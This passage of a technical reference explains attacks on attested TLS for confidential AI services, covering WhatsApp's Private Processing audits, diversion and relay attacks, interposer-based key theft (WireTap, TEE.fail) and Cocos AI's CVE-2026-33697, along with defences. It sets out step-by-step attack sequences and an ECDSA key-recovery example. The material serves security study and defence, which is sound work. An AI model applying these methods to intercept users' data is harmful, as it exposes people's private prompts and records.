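A dishonest Meta engineer could therefore have downloaded a published key, signed false evidence with it and run a false server behind the gateway, all without breaking any hardware. The evidence could have included each phone's nonce, so the fix for the replay attack would not have helped. This is why Hess and colleagues rated the attack's difficulty as medium, below that of the replay attack.

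Meta considers attacks that defeat its attestation method out of scope because they "would require collusion with our hardware vendors". This is not true for the older processors, since researchers extracted the published keys without AMD's help.

The simplest defence is to put a list of approved hardware identifiers in the app. The phone must read the identifier from AMD's certificate, because anyone with a stolen attestation key can write a false identifier in the evidence. But the list would need an update for every new server, which is awkward for a large service.

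Hess and colleagues preferred a certification authority that Meta would control. It would work in four steps:

1. Meta inspects a new machine and gives it a certificate containing its processor's identifier.
2. The machine uses the private key for that certificate to sign the TLS certificates that its TEE generates.
3. The phone checks that the chain leads to Meta's root key.
4. The phone compares the identifier in Meta's certificate with the one in AMD's.

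An attacker with a published attestation key would fail at step 2 because they would lack the private key for a machine certificate. Hess and colleagues also wanted each machine to keep this private key only in temporary memory and to lose power if anyone opened its case. Staff would seal the case with numbered labels, and a public log would list every approved processor.

They advised against AMD's alternative type of attestation key, which a company can install on many of its machines. An attacker who extracted the key from one processor could sign evidence elsewhere, and the log would not show which machine it came from.

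Meta chose a more limited solution. It records each machine's hardware identifier at enrolment so that it can detect later changes. It also publishes a digest of each AMD processor certificate in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can search the log for processors whose keys have leaked, but can't tell whether a listed processor is undamaged or where it is. Meta considers this sufficient for now but plans to add cryptographic proof of each machine's identity. Hess and colleagues classed the issue as only partially resolved.

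Bakos Lang and colleagues reported a related finding, which Meta had not fixed by the end of their review because the company planned further development. They thought the gateway's encryption key offered some protection, since a successful connection shows that Meta's infrastructure took part. This reassures a user worried about outsiders, but not one worried about an engineer working behind the gateway, who is part of that infrastructure.

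Users can turn on a WhatsApp feature, off by default, that produces a report of each request. The report includes the attestation report and AMD's certificate chain, which a researcher could compare with the log.

### Older TLS and permissive ciphers

Meta's design documents specified TLS 1.3, but the reviewers found that clients and servers were using TLS 1.2 with their library's default cipher list. In practice, they negotiated a modern cipher with forward secrecy, so someone who later stole the server's long-term key could not use it to decrypt recorded sessions.

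TLS 1.2 also allows ciphers in which the client encrypts a secret directly to the key in the server's certificate. If a later version of the software had supported only those ciphers, the client and server would still have connected without an error, but anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole the certificate's private key could have read the prompts. This would have been especially harmful while the TEE used one key for all its connections.

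TLS 1.2 also needs an extra exchange of messages before the phone can send its prompt. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged TLS 1.2 secure enough if developers implement it correctly, and Hess and colleagues rated the issue informational. Meta's clients now allow only TLS 1.3 for these connections.

### What Meta fixed and what remained

By the end of the Trail of Bits review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partially resolved 4. It left the other 8, all of low or informational severity, unresolved and gave a reason for each. The 2026 article says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but according to the full report, Meta had only partially resolved 2 of the 8 high-severity issues. One concerns the listing of machines. The other is that outsiders cannot rebuild the virtual machine's software from source code and confirm that it matches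 the logged hash.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group, which also examined Google's service, spent 115 person-days on their audit in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of 4 and left 1 for later.

One of the fixed findings concerned confusion between types of TEE. A phone should accept an orchestrator but not a model server, even though both run approved software. Meta responded by labelling each transparency proof with the type of software it covers. Hess and colleagues found in April 2025 that clients still accepted any label on a trusted list, and advised Meta to require the exact type for each connection. In the October 2026 version, Meta states that phones reject any proof not labelled for the orchestrator.

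Another weakness is that the model servers do not check the orchestrator's evidence, although the orchestrator checks theirs. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that an attacker could temporarily replace the orchestrator with a hostile program, use it to break into a model server, and then restore the original. The genuine orchestrator would then keep sending prompts to the compromised server. The model servers keep nothing from earlier requests, so a hostile request has no lasting effect unless it exploits a flaw in their software. They therefore have to reject malformed requests safely, even though only the orchestrator is supposed to send them requests.

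## Diversion attacks: valid attestation from the wrong machine

An ordinary TLS certificate contains the server's hostname, but attestation evidence usually doesn't. If a protocol sends evidence in place of the certificate, the client can confirm that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right program, but not that the machine belongs to the right service. In a diversion attack, an attacker exploits this by redirecting the client to a different machine. The nonce that Meta added to WhatsApp's evidence doesn't prevent this, because the other machine can put the same nonce in its own evidence.

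Sardar reported the problem to the IETF's TLS working group on 26 February 2025. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) published the full analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, at the security conference AsiaCCS.

### Two protocols without a hostname

The researchers modelled two protocols that use evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. One is Interoperable RA-TLS, a version of Intel's RA-TLS in which the server obtains its evidence before the handshake. The other is draft-fossati-tls-attestation, a proposal to the IETF that adds a nonce from the client. In both, the server sends the evidence in the TLS Certificate message and signs the handshake with its session signing key.

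Sardar objects that these protocols replace authentication with attestation when they should use both. A customer who wants to reach www.deutsche-bank.de, for example, learns that some computer has the expected software but can no longer be sure that it is the bank's computer.

### What ProVerif can prove

The researchers tested both protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist. Its input is a description of the messages each party sends and the checks it makes. ProVerif represents cryptographic operations as symbols with fixed rules. For example, an attacker who has encrypt(prompt, key) can recover the prompt from it only with the key. The attacker may intercept, change and combine messages from any number of sessions, and ProVerif works out what the attacker could learn or make the parties accept as true.

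The user also has to write each security goal as a logical statement. For server authentication, the statement is roughly that whenever a client finishes a handshake with certain parameters, the intended server has finished one with the same parameters. If ProVerif proves this, no sequence of messages in the model can violate it. If the proof fails, ProVerif can often produce a sequence that violates the statement, which the user can check by hand, but sometimes it can neither prove nor disprove the statement.

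The symbols in a proof of this kind have no length and take no time to process, so ProVerif would not detect that Oak Session's queues can fill a server's memory. ProVerif also examines a model of the protocol rather than the program, so it can't detect that a developer forgot to write a check. It would have found the Terrapin attack on SSH only if someone had included the message counters in the model.

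The results also depend on their assumptions. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) assumes, among other things, that measurements are accurate, that the client already has the correct reference values, and that the machine does not change between measurement and use. The model does allow attestation keys and session signing keys to leak. It treats the client and the verifier as one party, so according to Sardar it covers only some of the possible attacks.

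| Goal | Interoperable RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Not met | Met |
| The attacker does not know the key that encrypts the client's data | Met | Met |
| The client has reached the intended server | Not met | Not met |
| The evidence belongs to this TLS connection | Not met | Not met |
| Both sides agree on all attestation and TLS parameters | Not met | Not met |

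Most of the goals have exceptions for failures caused by a leaked key or a broken algorithm. For example, the encryption key must stay secret only as long as the attestation key and the session signing key both do. Server authentication has the same exceptions but fails even when none of them applies, so an attacker can break it without stealing anything. The goal that ties evidence to a connection has no exceptions, which makes it harder to meet.

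### Tracing a diversion between two machines

Suppose a service runs its model on machine A, a genuine TEE. The attacker has machine B and has extracted its attestation key. The hardware manufacturer certified both machines' keys, and the client accepts either. In Sardar's slides tracing this attack, both machines belong to the same cloud provider, but B could be anywhere in the world.

1. The client starts a connection to the service and sends the nonce 3170.
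2. The attacker, who controls part of the network, directs the connection to B.
3. An ordinary program on B, outside any TEE, makes a session key pair and takes part in the Diffie-Hellman exchange.
4. The attacker writes a false statement containing A's published measurements, the nonce 3170 and a hash of B's session public key. They sign it with B's attestation key.
5. B sends this evidence to the client and signs the handshake transcript with its session signing key.
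6. The client finds the right measurements, the right nonce and valid signatures. It sends the prompt, and the program on B reads it.

On machine B, the attacker entered the software measurement by hand, whereas machine A's hardware would have measured the software before signing.

A takes no part in this attack, whereas in a relay attack the attacker has to obtain evidence from a genuine TEE during the session. Binding the evidence more tightly to the session wouldn't expose B, because B is the machine at the other end and the evidence does belong to that session. Sending the evidence after the handshake isn't enough on its own either. In February 2025, Sardar suspected that an early draft that did this was also open to diversion.

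### Diversion when attestation is perfect

An attacker can also divert a client without a stolen key, by directing the connection to another genuine TEE that runs the same software and returns true evidence. Sardar and colleagues point out that the attacker can use any such server, anywhere.

This breaks server authentication, but the harm depends on what the software does. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a document assistant to many hospitals. Every hospital runs the same program, and a settings file outside the measurements determines where it saves transcripts. The attacker rents a TEE, starts the genuine program and enters the address of their own storage. They then divert a doctor's computer to this copy. The computer accepts the evidence and sends a patient's record, which the program saves to the attacker's storage.

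If the program had kept nothing and had no such settings, the attacker would have gained very little. The record would have gone into a TEE that the attacker couldn't read, and would have disappeared when the session ended. This matches the ProVerif result that the client's encryption key stays secret as long as no other key leaks.

Diverting a session to another machine could still break the law. Sardar notes that some regulations require data to stay in a particular place or on particular machines. A client can't enforce such a rule if it can't tell two data centres apart.

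### What it takes to steal an attestation key

When Sardar first reported the stolen-key attack, the main evidence that keys could leak was the Foreshadow attack of 2018. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted keys from server processors with cheap equipment.

Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the encrypted data passing through. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows some of the data can therefore build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to their contents.

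*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this reveals a signing key. ECDSA, the usual signature method, needs a secret number *k* that the signer uses once. The program splits *k* into groups of bits and looks up each group in a table of precomputed values. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries. The researchers matched the ciphertext of each looked-up value to an entry in their dictionary to recover *k* a few bits at a time.

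Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from a single signature. If *z* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, and *n* is a public number, then

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) ÷ *k* (mod *n*), so *d* = (*s*·*k* − *z*) ÷ *r* (mod *n*)

With *n* = 23, *z* = 4, *r* = 3, *s* = 6 and *k* = 7, the attacker computes 6 × 7 − 4 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 23. Dividing 15 by 3 gives the private key, 5.

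| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel |
| Intel key extracted | SGX attestation key | Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies attestation keys |
| Reported time | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |

The time and cost for WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the three minutes from Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Neither time includes building the equipment and learning to use it. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues made their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser.

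The key from TEE.fail is especially useful for diversion because it lets an attacker certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX evidence without a TEE. The attacked machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a client that insisted on the latest patches would have accepted the forgeries. The researchers also ran a language-model interface that had no TEE protection but passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing by using an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer.

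Their results for AMD are narrower. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, but report no theft of AMD's own attestation key. An attacker could use this method to steal the session signing key from approved software running on the attacker's own AMD machine. If the software makes a new key for each session, as WhatsApp's now does, the attacker would have to steal each new key before the client timed out.

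The TEE.fail and WireTap attacks showed that the hardest step in a diversion is now within a hobbyist's budget. The researchers stole keys, forged evidence and used it to break real systems, including blockchain networks that let anyone join with an acceptable machine. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, writes that these attacks "practically exploited" diversion. This slightly overstates the result, because an attacker on such a blockchain network openly runs one of the machines and has no need to redirect a connection meant for someone else.

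### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and declined to assign a vulnerability number. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so new firmware would not be enough.

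The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who picks a cloud provider with guarded buildings and can be sure of reaching it. It doesn't hold for a client whose connection an attacker can divert. The attacker can buy a server, open it at home and use its key to impersonate a machine in any data centre, however well guarded. Intel partly acknowledges this by advising clients to understand how well a platform is physically protected and noting that owners can identify the platforms they control.

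### Keeping the hostname check

Sardar recommends that the server present both an ordinary certificate for its hostname and attestation evidence for its software. An attacker who diverts the client to another hospital's TEE then fails because they lack the private key for the hostname. Stealing an attestation key from a random machine is also no longer enough.

TLS 1.3 makes this awkward because the CertificateVerify message can prove possession of only one private key. Sardar modelled five changes to the handshake, such as sending two CertificateVerify messages, one signed with each key. All five restored server authentication.

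The client must also know that both keys belong to the same endpoint. Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch keeps the ordinary certificate and uses attestation to show that the server's key share for the current connection came from inside the TEE.

The weakness of this defence is the hostname key. If the operator holds a copy outside the TEE, a dishonest employee with access to it can impersonate the hostname on any machine. The key therefore needs to stay inside the TEE, and one way to put it there is through a key broker, a server that releases secrets to any machine with acceptable evidence. Sardar shows that an attacker can divert this step too. Machine B forges evidence with A's measurements, the broker sends B the secret, and B can then also pass the hostname check. To prevent this, the broker has to verify which machine it is connected to before that machine has the hostname key.

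### Permitted chips and revoked keys

A client or key broker can do that by accepting only listed processors. Chuang and colleagues describe such lists as stricter than checking that a machine is in some secure cloud, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting both methods. Meta's public record of its processors is a partial step toward this restriction.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to do this check without putting the whole list in every client. As in the scheme that Hess and colleagues suggested to Meta, the organisation that runs the machines certifies each processor's identifier, and the client compares the certified identifier with that of the processor that signed the evidence. Someone with B's key can download A's certificate, but the manufacturer certified B's key for a different processor, so the identifiers don't match.

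The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. An alternative that ties the machine to a data centre through a separate security chip takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for the chip's signed statement alone. Intel has its own version of owner-signed certificates, but only for SGX and TDX.

For AMD, Sakurai's design can read the identifier from the evidence, so the client still needs to check it against AMD's certificate, as WhatsApp's auditors advised. Sardar adds that the platform and owner fields are typically empty, and that a dishonest operator can supply a compromised machine's identifier.

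Revocation instead accepts every processor except those known to be compromised. It fails against a careful thief because the attack needs only one compromised machine that is missing from the revocation list, and Sardar observes that the thief has no reason to report it. Revocation is more useful when combined with a list of permitted chips. Sakurai, for example, lets an organisation withdraw its own certificate for a machine it has sold or lost, without waiting for the manufacturer.

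The table compares the defences, assuming that the client ties every check to the same session:

| Client checks | Genuine TEE run by someone else | Stolen key from an outside machine | Service's own machine, compromised by its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
| Evidence and hostname | Attack fails unless the attacker has the hostname key | Attack fails unless the attacker has the hostname key | Attack works |
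| Evidence and permitted chips | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack works |
| Evidence and revocation list | Attack works | Attack works until someone reports the theft | Attack works until someone reports the theft |

None of these defences stops the attack in the last column, where an operator physically opens one of their own listed servers, because that server has the right hostname and the right chip. Sakurai excludes this case and leaves physical security to the organisation. Publishing the list helps a little because outsiders can see when the operator adds a machine, but they can't see who has had physical access to the servers.

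### When the machine does not matter

A user of an AI service may reasonably object that it doesn't matter which machine handles a request, as long as the software is right and the hardware is sound. The service moves requests between thousands of servers anyway, and users can't tell from a hostname whether the software keeps a copy of their prompts.

That view is correct under fairly strict conditions. The measurements must cover every setting that affects where data goes. The program must keep nothing that a different customer or operator could later retrieve, and there must be no rule requiring the data to stay in a particular country. The client also needs to know that the approved program prevents its operator from accessing the client's data. Rescorla (writing as Ekr, 2025) asked the TLS working group which properties of the code would show whether an operator could read individual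 responses, and argued that the draft should give at least some guidance on this.

The remaining condition is that no attacker has an attestation key the client would accept. Since October 2025, a client that accepts any up-to-date Intel server has had to trust everyone who owns one. The client needs to know that the server belongs to a group whose owner keeps strangers away from the memory slots, but it still doesn't need to know which server in the group is answering.

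## Relay attacks: the 2026 vulnerability in Cocos AI and similar systems

A list of permitted chips can stop a client from accepting evidence from a stranger's machine, but it doesn't ensure that the client's connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence. In a relay attack, an attacker in the middle passes the client's challenge to a genuine TEE, receives valid evidence, and presents it on its own connection to the client. Gu and colleagues call the outcome "endpoint-substitution relay". The attacker reads the request in plain text and forwards it to the real service, so the user gets a normal answer and has no reason to be suspicious.

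The best-documented case is CVE-2026-33697, a vulnerability in Cocos AI. Cocos AI is an open-source platform from the company Ultraviolet that lets several organisations run AI programs on their combined data without revealing it to each other.

### Cocos AI's original handshake

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model on this platform. Its staff use a command-line client, which connects to a program called the agent inside a confidential virtual machine. As Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's technical response to the findings, the client opened a new TLS connection for every command:

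1. The client generates a random 64-byte nonce, writes it as 128 hexadecimal digits, adds ".nonce" and puts the result in the server-name field of its ClientHello.
2. The agent reads the nonce and makes a new key pair for ECDSA signatures on P-256, a standard elliptic curve. The private half is the session signing key.
3. The agent hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the processor for evidence with that hash in the report data.
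4. The agent puts the evidence in an extension field of a certificate for the new public key, and sends the certificate to the client.
5. The agent signs the handshake transcript with the session signing key.
6. The client recomputes the hash, compares it with the report data, verifies AMD's or Intel's signature, and checks the rest of the evidence against a policy file.

The hash in step 3 is

report data = SHA3-512(public key ∥ nonce)

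SHA3-512 produces a 64-byte hash, the same size as the report data field on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The policy file can contain the expected measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel, the minimum firmware versions, and the identifier of a particular chip.

Two details of this design look alarming, although neither causes the relay. The server-name field normally contains a hostname, which identifies the website the client wants when one machine hosts many. The agent is the only service in its virtual machine and doesn't need a hostname, so the developers used the field to carry the nonce. They concede that a network device that checks the field's format could cause problems. Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product for running containers in TEEs, once used the field the same way. Edgeless Systems later moved the nonce to a field meant for protocol names, according to Sardar,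 Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*.

The client also turned off the usual certificate check with the InsecureSkipVerify setting, because most of these certificates were self-signed. In Go, the language Cocos AI uses, this setting skips the check of the certificate's issuer and hostname, but the TLS library still verifies the handshake signature from step 5. The client used a custom check instead, and any mistake in it could have left the connection unverified.

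### Forwarding the challenge

To see what that signature contributes, consider a simpler design whose report data contains only the nonce. Sardar and colleagues show how an attacker defeats it. In the hospital example, the attacker controls the network in front of the agent:

1. The client sends a ClientHello with the nonce 5518. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the agent and sends the same nonce.
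3. The agent returns genuine evidence containing 5518. The attacker is the client on this connection, so they can decrypt the handshake messages and copy the evidence.
4. The attacker makes an ordinary key pair on their own computer, puts the evidence in a certificate for that key, and completes the handshake with the hospital's client.
5. The client finds the right nonce, the right measurements and a valid hardware signature, and sends the patient records.
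6. The attacker reads the records, forwards them to the agent, and returns the agent's answer.

The agent cannot verify who chose the nonce, nor can the client verify who received the evidence. The attacker did not steal a key or break any hardware.

### What a bound public key adds

This attack fails at step 4 against Cocos AI because the report data contains a hash of the agent's public key, so the client would detect a certificate with any other key. The attacker has to forward the agent's certificate unchanged and then produce a signature that matches it.

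The small Diffie-Hellman example from the start of this reference shows why that is difficult. If the attacker replaces the client's 8 and the agent's 17 with 21, the two transcripts differ and the client rejects the agent's signature. If the attacker forwards 8 and 17 unchanged, the signature is valid, but the attacker can't compute the shared secret, 12, and can only pass along ciphertext.

Cocos AI's design ties the evidence to the shared secret as long as the private key has not leaked. The evidence identifies the public key, the public key verifies the signature, and the signature covers the Diffie-Hellman numbers that produce the secret.

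Miladinovic and colleagues criticize their own product more harshly than this, writing that it has no cryptographic binding between the evidence and the TLS session, and that the evidence doesn't prove that the attested key is the one used in the Diffie-Hellman exchange. But in TLS 1.3 the certificate's key is never used to perform that exchange. It signs the numbers exchanged. A fairer criticism is that the connection between evidence and session depends entirely on one private key staying secret.

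### When the signing key leaks

If the attacker can obtain that private key in time, the relay works again:

1. The client sends its nonce and its Diffie-Hellman number, 8. The attacker intercepts them.
2. The attacker opens a connection to the agent with the same nonce.
3. The agent makes a new key pair and returns a certificate with evidence that covers the public key and the nonce.
4. The attacker extracts the session signing key from the TEE before the client gives up waiting.
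5. The attacker sends the client their own number, 21, followed by the agent's certificate, and signs the client's transcript with the stolen key.
6. Every check succeeds. The client computes the shared secret 18 and encrypts the records with keys derived from it. The attacker computes the same secret and decrypts them.

The evidence is genuine and unaltered, and it identifies the key that signed the handshake. But it contains nothing about 8, 21 or 18, so the client can't tell that the agent took part in a different exchange.

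In TLS 1.3, an attacker can't decrypt the client's traffic with the session signing key, although a diagram by Miladinovic and colleagues shows this happening. The key diagram in the slides by Sardar and colleagues shows that the traffic keys are derived from the Diffie-Hellman secret and the transcript, while the signing key only produces a signature. The attacker in the example can decrypt the records because they chose the exponent that produces 21. They need the stolen signing key only to make the client accept that number.

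As in WhatsApp's case, a stolen signing key doesn't decrypt recorded traffic from past sessions, and the client's nonce makes old evidence useless for later connections. The attacker has to be in the middle of the connection and obtain its key during the handshake, which lasts a few seconds.

### Seven bindings and three levels

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested whether any choice of report data would prevent relay when a server attests during the handshake. They modelled seven choices in ProVerif, the protocol-analysis program also used to find the diversion attacks, and published the analysis at the security conference ESORICS in 2026. They started from a protocol in which they had already fixed the diversion attack, to show that relay would remain.

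For each possibility they tested whether the evidence was tied to the Diffie-Hellman secret (level 1), to the client's handshake traffic key (level 2) and to the client's application traffic key (level 3), which encrypts the data. The results and the systems using each design come from Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, a draft that they regularly update:

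| No. | Report data contains | Used by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS random value | None listed | No | No | No |
| 2 | Client's attestation nonce | None listed | No | No | No |
| 3 | Early exporter value | None listed | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed | No | No | No |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter value | None listed | Yes | No | No |
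| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Contrast, Meta's Private Processing, an industry group's reference program | No | No | No |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter value | An early IETF draft | Yes | No | No |
| – | The researchers' proposed repair | None listed | Yes | Yes | No |

The reference program came from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association. The researchers have revised some of these entries. In March 2026 they listed Meta under the first design, but they now list it under the sixth, in line with Meta's white paper. They also changed their results. Miladinovic and colleagues, responding to the January presentation, report that no existing design reached even level 1, but three are listed in the table as reaching it.

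Level 1 depends on the early exporter value. This value isn't secret, but both sides compute it from the ClientHello, which includes the client's Diffie-Hellman number. If the attacker replaces that number when contacting the agent, the exporter value changes and the client rejects the evidence. If the attacker keeps the number, the agent encrypts the evidence with a key that the attacker can't compute. The attacker would therefore have to get the evidence from somewhere other than the TLS connection.

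The early exporter value can't reach level 2 because it contains nothing from the ServerHello, which comes later. The researchers' proposed repair ties the evidence to both opening messages by adding a value to the message that carries the server's signature. They attach little importance to level 2 in itself, because the client's handshake traffic key encrypts only the client's Finished message. No design reaches level 3, because no evidence sent during the handshake can. The researchers note that this limit also holds when the client and server share a key from an earlier connection. Their model covers only server authentication, and they make no claims about connections in which both sides authenticate.

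A "No" at level 1 can have two causes. Designs that use only a nonce fail against any attacker who can intercept the connection. Designs that include the public key but not the early exporter fail because the model allows the session signing key to leak. Miladinovic and colleagues list among the researchers' findings that any binding involving the server's public key also requires the assumption that the private key stays secret. The table alone does not show that Cocos AI was less exposed than a system with no key in its evidence.

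Sardar and colleagues describe all seven designs as vulnerable to relay. What the attacker would gain is less clear for the three that reach level 1. In those designs, the client and the TEE share a Diffie-Hellman secret that the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker shouldn't be able to read the prompt. If a design fails at a higher level, the two sides might disagree about a later part of the handshake. The Terrapin attack on SSH showed that this is a real defect in a security protocol, but it is less serious than an attacker reading patient records.

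### The disclosure record

The researchers reported the problem privately in October 2025, and the public record built up over the following year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Researchers notify the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | Vendor acknowledges the report |
| 11 January 2026 | Researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | Vendor announces the problem publicly |
| 23 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory with a severity score of 7.8 |
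| 26 March 2026 | CVE-2026-33697 appears with a score of 7.5 |
| 9–10 July 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, acknowledges the flaw in two of its TLS libraries |
| 17–22 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declares its reference program vulnerable and archives it |
| 23 July 2026 | Authors withdraw the IETF draft that many of these systems resembled |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes its first advisory for Contrast, with a score of 7.4 |

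The dates come from the draft by Sardar and colleagues, who credit Sardar alone with the first Contrast advisory. Cocos AI has since moved attestation to after the handshake, and later advisories for both products have scores that reach at least 9.1.

According to the official record, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), the attacker must first extract the session signing key, through physical access to the server or through attacks that exploit the processor's speculative execution or other side channels. The record also states that the complete redesign of Cocos AI's attested TLS code in version 0.7.0 did not remove the weakness.

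The record's description includes version 0.8.2 among the affected releases, but its machine-readable list of affected versions stops just before 0.8.2. A security scanner that relied on the list would have reported 0.8.2 as safe. The change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that a correction on 10 April marked every version from 0.4.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0 as affected.

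No patch existed when the record appeared. MITRE lists measures that reduce the risk, such as updating firmware, checking every available field of the evidence, and having both sides authenticate with certificates from a certification authority. Mutual authentication helps less than it might seem to, because in TLS 1.3 the server sends its certificate before it has checked the client's, so an attacker can collect the agent's evidence and then disconnect. With a stolen signing key, the attacker could present the agent's properly issued certificate to the hospital and receive the records. They couldn't log in to the agent as the hospital, so they couldn't return a genuine answer, and the hospital's staff might notice the problem.

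### How a signing key could leak

How much the vulnerability matters depends on how an attacker could get the signing key and what else they would get with it. If the same break-in reveals the prompt, the attacker does not need a relay.

| Source of the leak | What the attacker probably also gets | Would evidence tied to the connection's secret help? |
|---|---|---|
| Side channel in the signing operation | Possibly nothing | Yes |
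| Someone outside the TEE supplied the key | Nothing | Yes |
| Software bug that exposes a stored key | Possibly nothing | Yes |
| Ability to read any of the TEE's memory | Exponents, traffic keys and prompts | No |
| Predictable random numbers | Diffie-Hellman exponents | Probably not |

The table is a judgement about typical cases. The most convincing attack on Cocos AI's original design uses a side channel in the signing operation. An attacker with the TEE.fail researchers' equipment could connect to the agent with the client's nonce, record the memory traffic while the agent signs that handshake, calculate the signing key, and use it to sign the client's handshake.

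Miladinovic and colleagues also cite SEVered, an earlier attack that extracted the memory of virtual machines on AMD processors. This example is weaker because SEVered exploited the original SEV design, and AMD later introduced SEV-SNP partly to stop the host from remapping memory in this way. An attacker who can read all of the memory also has simpler options than a relay.

Sardar and colleagues mention in their slides two ways to obtain the private key without attacking the hardware. One is through a vulnerability in the program's code. The other is through provisioning at runtime, where something outside the TEE supplies the key when the program starts. A company might do this so that many servers can share one certificate. Whoever runs the system that supplies the key then has a copy and can impersonate every TEE that uses it. Cocos AI's agent avoided this danger by generating its own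 key. Even when a certification authority issued its certificate, the agent sent only a signing request containing the public key.

Weak randomness is a less obvious way to expose a private key. A program makes the key from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can calculate the key. Sardar and colleagues mention generators that start with too little randomness and virtual machines that resume from a copy and repeat the same random sequence. They also cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could cause an instruction to return values that weren't random enough while reporting success. OpenSSL has a build option that lets it use this instruction to seed its random number generator. The researchers say this doesn't show that any attested TLS system was compromised.

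Evidence can't reveal such a problem directly, because the hardware doesn't interpret the report data. The measurements may help if they cover the code that generates the key, but correct code can still receive bad random numbers.

Weak randomness is also a poor argument for binding attestation evidence more tightly to the connection. The session signing key and the Diffie-Hellman exponent typically come from the same random generator inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who can predict one may well be able to predict the other. The attacker could then decrypt recorded traffic without a relay, even if the evidence were perfectly bound to the connection.

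### The dispute over severity

Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation should give a client more than a new way to depend on a secret key. In their slides, they write that a bound public key gives "no protection" if anyone other than the attested program can use the matching private key. Ordinary TLS also fails when its private key leaks, so on this view attestation adds complexity but little security. Miladinovic and colleagues summarise the finding similarly, writing that attestation in these systems doesn't bring the benefit one might expect.

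The Cocos AI team accepted the analysis but disagreed about how much it matters in practice. They replied that an attacker must both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection, which takes considerable skill on properly configured hardware. They also conceded that a careful design shouldn't "stake everything on a single assumption".

Anjuna, another vendor, makes a similar case in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. It calls the research excellent but objects to headlines that said confidential computing's core trust mechanism was broken. It argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Sakurai goes further, classifying designs that bind the server's certificate into the evidence as robust and only those that bind just a nonce as "weak". Under that classification, Cocos AI's original design was robust.

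Both camps describe the same attack but disagree about whether a protocol should be expected to stay secure if its signing key leaks. The researchers go too far if they mean that attestation added almost nothing to Cocos AI. With ordinary TLS, the operator can hold the private key and read every prompt. Cocos AI's evidence showed the client that the key was tied to approved software inside a TEE, so a dishonest operator would first have to find a key leak. A hospital that doesn't trust its cloud provider would use the platform mainly for this protection.

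The vendors' reply is also incomplete because it covers only theft from the machine the client intended to use. If the client's policy doesn't name a chip, the attacker can run the same agent on their own machine at home, attack it with an interposer, and relay the client's nonce to it. Sakurai's certificates for an organisation's own machines would stop this, but they wouldn't help against a key that leaks through a software bug or that an operator supplied from outside.

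The researchers also present their result as evidence for formal methods, because Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's service without using any and hadn't reported the relay. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hess and colleagues had described much the same danger, in which a false server used a stolen key and a copied certificate. Forwarding a nonce became relevant only after Meta added one on their advice. However, the researchers used ProVerif to compare every candidate binding systematically under the same assumptions, which the review had not done.

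### What the score of 7.5 measures

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines estimates of the damage and of how easily an attacker can cause it. MITRE's record lists the attack as complex, requiring local access and a low level of privilege, and causing serious loss of confidentiality and integrity. It also lists "scope" as changed, meaning the flaw affects resources beyond the component that contains it.

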